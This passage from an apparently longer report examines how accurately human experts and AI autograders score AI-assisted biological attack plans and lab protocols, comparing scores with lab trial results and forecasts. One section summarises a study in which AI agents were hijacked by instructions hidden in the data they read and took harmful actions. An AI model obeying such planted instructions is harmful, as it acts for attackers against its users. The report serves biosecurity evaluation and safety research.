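Researchers can't show graders the outcomes of the plans, but they can show them how their scores compare with other people's. After the biopsy study, the pathologists could take a course that compared their readings with those of the specialists and the other participants. Graders could take a similar course on practice plans before a trial, and it would show harsh graders that they score more harshly than others. But it would also teach a grader who had correctly spotted an unusual danger to score like everyone else. To avoid that, the practice items should include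 laboratory procedures whose results are already known.

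## Expert scores compared with automated scores and laboratory results

Laboratory procedures with known results can show whether graders' scores are correct, not just whether the graders agree. A cheaper and more common check is to have an autograder score the same answers. Researchers have tried both in biology, mostly on harmless or partial versions of the work that an attack plan describes.

### RAND's machine graders

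Persaud and colleagues used an autograder to score laboratory protocols that 11 AI models had written. They reported, as a preliminary finding, that the autograder had reached "parity with human experts", and called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. Their published summary gives no figure for how close the match was.

Dev and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using the 48 biology answers described earlier. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak AI model, had written these answers to questions from the first study. They measured how far other graders' scores were, on average, from the mean of the three biologists' grades, as a percentage of the scale. The other graders included AI models and three research assistants who had taken at most an introductory university biology course.

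| Grader, given the whole rubric at once | Average distance from the biologists' grade | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 points | 8.6 to 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 points | 8.6 to 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 points | 10.2 to 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 points | 12.5 to 23.8 |
| Three research assistants | 18.7 points | 15.6 to 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 points | 20.7 to 32.3 |

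GPT-4.1's advantage over the research assistants shrank to 1.5 points and was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for differences between individual graders. The model's clearest advantage was that it cost less than a thousandth as much as the assistants.

These results don't show parity with experts, because Dev and colleagues did not measure how much one biologist's grades differed from the other two's. The main chapters of their report also include no agreement statistic for the three biologists.

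Average distance can be misleading in the same way as percent agreement. If the biologists' grades had a standard deviation of 15 points, a program that gave every answer the same middling grade would be off by about 12 points on average, about the same as GPT-4.1.

### How expert error limits the comparison

Even a perfect automated grader would differ from the biologists' average grade, because the biologists make errors. The next table shows by how much, assuming those errors are random and independent. Its last column estimates GPT-4.1's accuracy in each case, given its measured distance of 12 points from the biologists' average.

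| Typical error of one biologist (standard deviation) | Distance a perfect machine would show | Typical error of GPT-4.1 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.3 points | 14.8 points |
| 10 points | 4.6 points | 13.9 points |
| 15 points | 6.9 points | 12.3 points |
| 20 points | 9.2 points | 9.6 points |

GPT-4.1 is about a third as accurate as a biologist if a biologist's typical error is 5 points, and about twice as accurate if it is 20 points. Figures on how closely the three biologists agreed would show which case applies. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong human grades and ambiguous questions may already prevent their tests from measuring further improvement.

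Researchers could test parity fairly by leaving out one biologist at a time and measuring how far that biologist's grade and the machine's grade each are from the average of the other two biologists' grades. Including the biologist's own grade in the average would make the biologist's distance look about a third smaller than it should.

This test needs several graders per item. In another of RAND's test sets, AI agents made 70 attempts to order DNA from a supplier, and only one biologist graded each attempt. GPT-4.1's scores differed from those grades by an average of 3.8 points, but nobody can tell how much of that difference was the biologist's error.

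### Machines that learn the experts' mistakes

Averaging experts' scores does not remove the mistakes they share, and an automated grader can learn those mistakes. Suppose real differences in quality cause 50% of the variance in experts' scores, shared mistakes cause 20% and individual errors cause 30%. An automated grader that always judged quality correctly would have a correlation of 0.71 with one expert's scores. A grader that had also learned the shared mistakes would have a correlation of 0.84. Researchers who chose between the two by agreement with experts would therefore choose the less accurate one.

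Similarly, a machine trained on the scores of the bakers Ana and Ben would learn to mark down the no-knead loaf, and both bakers would think the machine graded well.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, which is a modest standard because reviewers agree poorly with each other. But the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings would probably learn that preference. If experts underrate an unusual route to an attack, a model trained on their scores will probably underrate it too.

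An AI judge may also be weakest at judging correctness, which matters most. In *From Intention To Implementation* (2024), three specialists checked an AI judge's verdicts on 18 AI-written biomedical protocols. They rated 91% of its verdicts on completeness as accurate, but only 71% of its verdicts on correctness. The specialists agreed with each other least about completeness (kappa 0.66) and most about correctness (0.95), so the questions about correctness had fairly clear answers that the AI judge often got wrong. Its true accuracy may be lower than these figures, because the specialists read its reasons before deciding whether it was right.

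Dev and colleagues note that AI graders can also favour longer answers and answers that the same model wrote. In an uplift study, the bias toward a model's own writing would raise the scores of AI-assisted plans, and the length bias would do the same whenever those plans were longer. Using graders from several companies would reduce the bias toward a model's own writing but might not reduce the length bias, because models trained on similar text may share that bias.

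### Three judges with the same blind spot

In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three AI models from different companies rate 188 records of AI agents at work. Attackers had tried to take control of the agents by hiding instructions in data the agents read. Working separately, the models rated the records on a scale from 0, for no harm, to 6, for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, far higher than in most of the studies of human experts.

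A rule-based program produced the reference ratings by comparing each agent's actions with the attacker's goal. It rated three records at level 6, and all three judges rated each of them at level 4.

The agreement statistics barely reflected this error. Alpha rose slightly, to 0.92, when Owiredu-Ashley included the program's ratings, because the program and the judges agreed on nearly everything else. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched the program on 97% of the records but underrated all of the worst ones.

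Three records are too few to show how often this would happen, and the reference was a program, not a panel of human experts. The judges were not lenient in general, since their average ratings were 0.01 to 0.30 levels higher than the program's. Their instructions may have contributed by telling them to score the "single worst outcome". Level 6 describes several actions together, so a judge who followed that phrase literally would have stopped at level 4.

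Fixed rules can also miss attacks. The test's original success check looked for an email to the attacker, so it recorded no attack when one agent sent the attacker a calendar invitation instead.

A panel of autograders could also agree about hundreds of hopeless attack plans and underrate the few dangerous ones. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a company can compare its autograder with either human experts or another autograder. Agreement with another autograder is weaker evidence, because the two may make the same errors. Whichever comparison a company uses, it should report agreement on the most serious cases separately.

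### A trial with measured results

Laboratory instruments can measure success without anyone scoring a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on five tasks that modelled producing a virus. Of the participants, 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had leading AI models from mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

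Instruments counted living cells and read DNA sequences. Two couriers, who took no part in the analysis, collected the samples under code names. The team mixed samples from both arms before testing, so the staff who assessed them did not know which arm each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly raised or greatly lowered the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

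AI may have helped modestly on other measures. In the AI arm, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other arm (p = 0.059). The AI arm also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, although the steps depend on one another, so these aren't 21 independent pieces of evidence. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

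Human judgement still affected the results through the pass marks. For one task, the researchers cut the mark to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended, to match what their own staff could achieve with the limited materials available. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either arm.

### Forecasts and results

The trial's results can also be compared with experts' forecasts. The researchers had made estimates to choose the trial's size, and a companion study surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows the share of participants that each group expected to complete the core tasks.

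| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning estimate | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Both groups overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. The error varied by task. The researchers had assumed that 58% of people with AI would succeed at growing cells, and 69% did. They had assumed that 85.5% would succeed at joining DNA fragments into a designed sequence, but only 12 of the 77 (16%) did.

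The forecasters predicted results for whole groups without reading anyone's plan, so their errors don't directly measure how accurate plan graders are. But Amazon's graders also estimated the chances that people with little training would succeed at unfamiliar technical work. They may have been too optimistic for the same reason, which would help explain why some of their estimates were so far above the historical record.

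Written tests had also suggested a larger benefit from AI than Active Site found in the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. The tasks and participants differed from Active Site's, so moving from computer to laboratory may not explain the whole gap. Even so, good written answers from a model did not guarantee that a beginner could carry them out.

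### Two readings of the same records

A laboratory measurement can show that a participant failed, but not whether the cause was poor technique or bad advice. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went back to the Active Site records to find out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the task of joining DNA fragments, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set.

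In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had requested the right fragments. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones. They checked laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person had used in their last attempt. By that measure, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong fragments, and four more had the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

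The two analyses gave the same verdict on the choice of fragments for only 37 of the 60 people (kappa 0.16). One team counted what people requested and the other counted what they used, so the difference came from the counting rule, as with the boiling-water recipe, and not from any disagreement about biology.

Rodriguez and colleagues' recoding required little judgment, because the DNA sequences determine which fragments fit together. Their description of it omits how many people read the notebooks and how closely the readers agreed. A second reader would still have been useful, since a novice's notes may be incomplete or unclear. Counting only the last attempt also matters, because someone who used the right fragments at first and then switched would be counted as having made the wrong choice.

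The researchers also read participants' conversations with the AI models. They concluded that the models had often given wrong advice, had made several consequential mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make, and had handled low-quality prompts poorly. Deciding which mistakes were consequential or which prompts were low-quality takes more judgement than checking a recommended fragment against the sequences, so agreement between readers matters more for those conclusions.

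Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong fragments or method might have failed at the practical work even with better advice. But if those 31 people had succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm would have completed the task instead of 12. The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence about newer models that give correct advice.

### Protocols scored on paper and then tried

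The most direct test of graders would be to have them score protocols on paper and then carry the protocols out. Several projects have done something similar:

- *BioPlanner* (2023) introduced automatic scoring for AI-written protocols, and its authors successfully carried out one experiment that a model had generated. One success can't show that the scores were accurate, because a protocol with a low score might have worked too.
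- Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, compared AI agents with human experts on biology tasks done by computer, and checked one task in a laboratory.
- OpenAI had a model propose changes to a routine laboratory procedure and tested them at the bench, with no human guiding the model between rounds.
- *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Staff without laboratory experience tried a harmless procedure with bacteria, with or without AI, and an instrument was to confirm whether it had worked.

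None of these projects set out to test whether experts can tell from the page which protocols will work.

A research team could use harmless protocols to test how well expert scores predict laboratory results. Graders might estimate the chance of success for each of 40 protocols, some with planted mistakes. Technicians who had not seen the estimates would then follow each protocol exactly as written. They would need to repeat each one several times, because a sound protocol can fail through bad luck or human error. If the protocols that graders gave a 20% chance worked about one time in five, those estimates would be well calibrated.

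With 40 protocols, a correlation of 0.50 between scores and results would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.70. That interval is wide, but it excludes zero, so it would show that the graders had some skill. If beginners also tried the protocols, the team could see how much the right score depends on who carries out the work.

### What a harmless test leaves out

Active Site's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from a list. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to combine. They caution that the results don't show whether someone could complete the whole process alone.

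An attacker would also have to avoid arrest and release the weapon, and a bench experiment can't test either step. Researchers can test some parts of acquisition harmlessly, as RAND did when it had AI agents try to order DNA, but an order placed for a study doesn't show whether a real attacker would attract attention.

Laboratory tests would mainly check the judgement of technical experts. They might show that Amazon's technical experts were right to doubt the science in the biological plans, but they couldn't show how often a working weapon would reach its target. Operational experts' estimates could still be compared only with the record of past attacks, which contains few successes.
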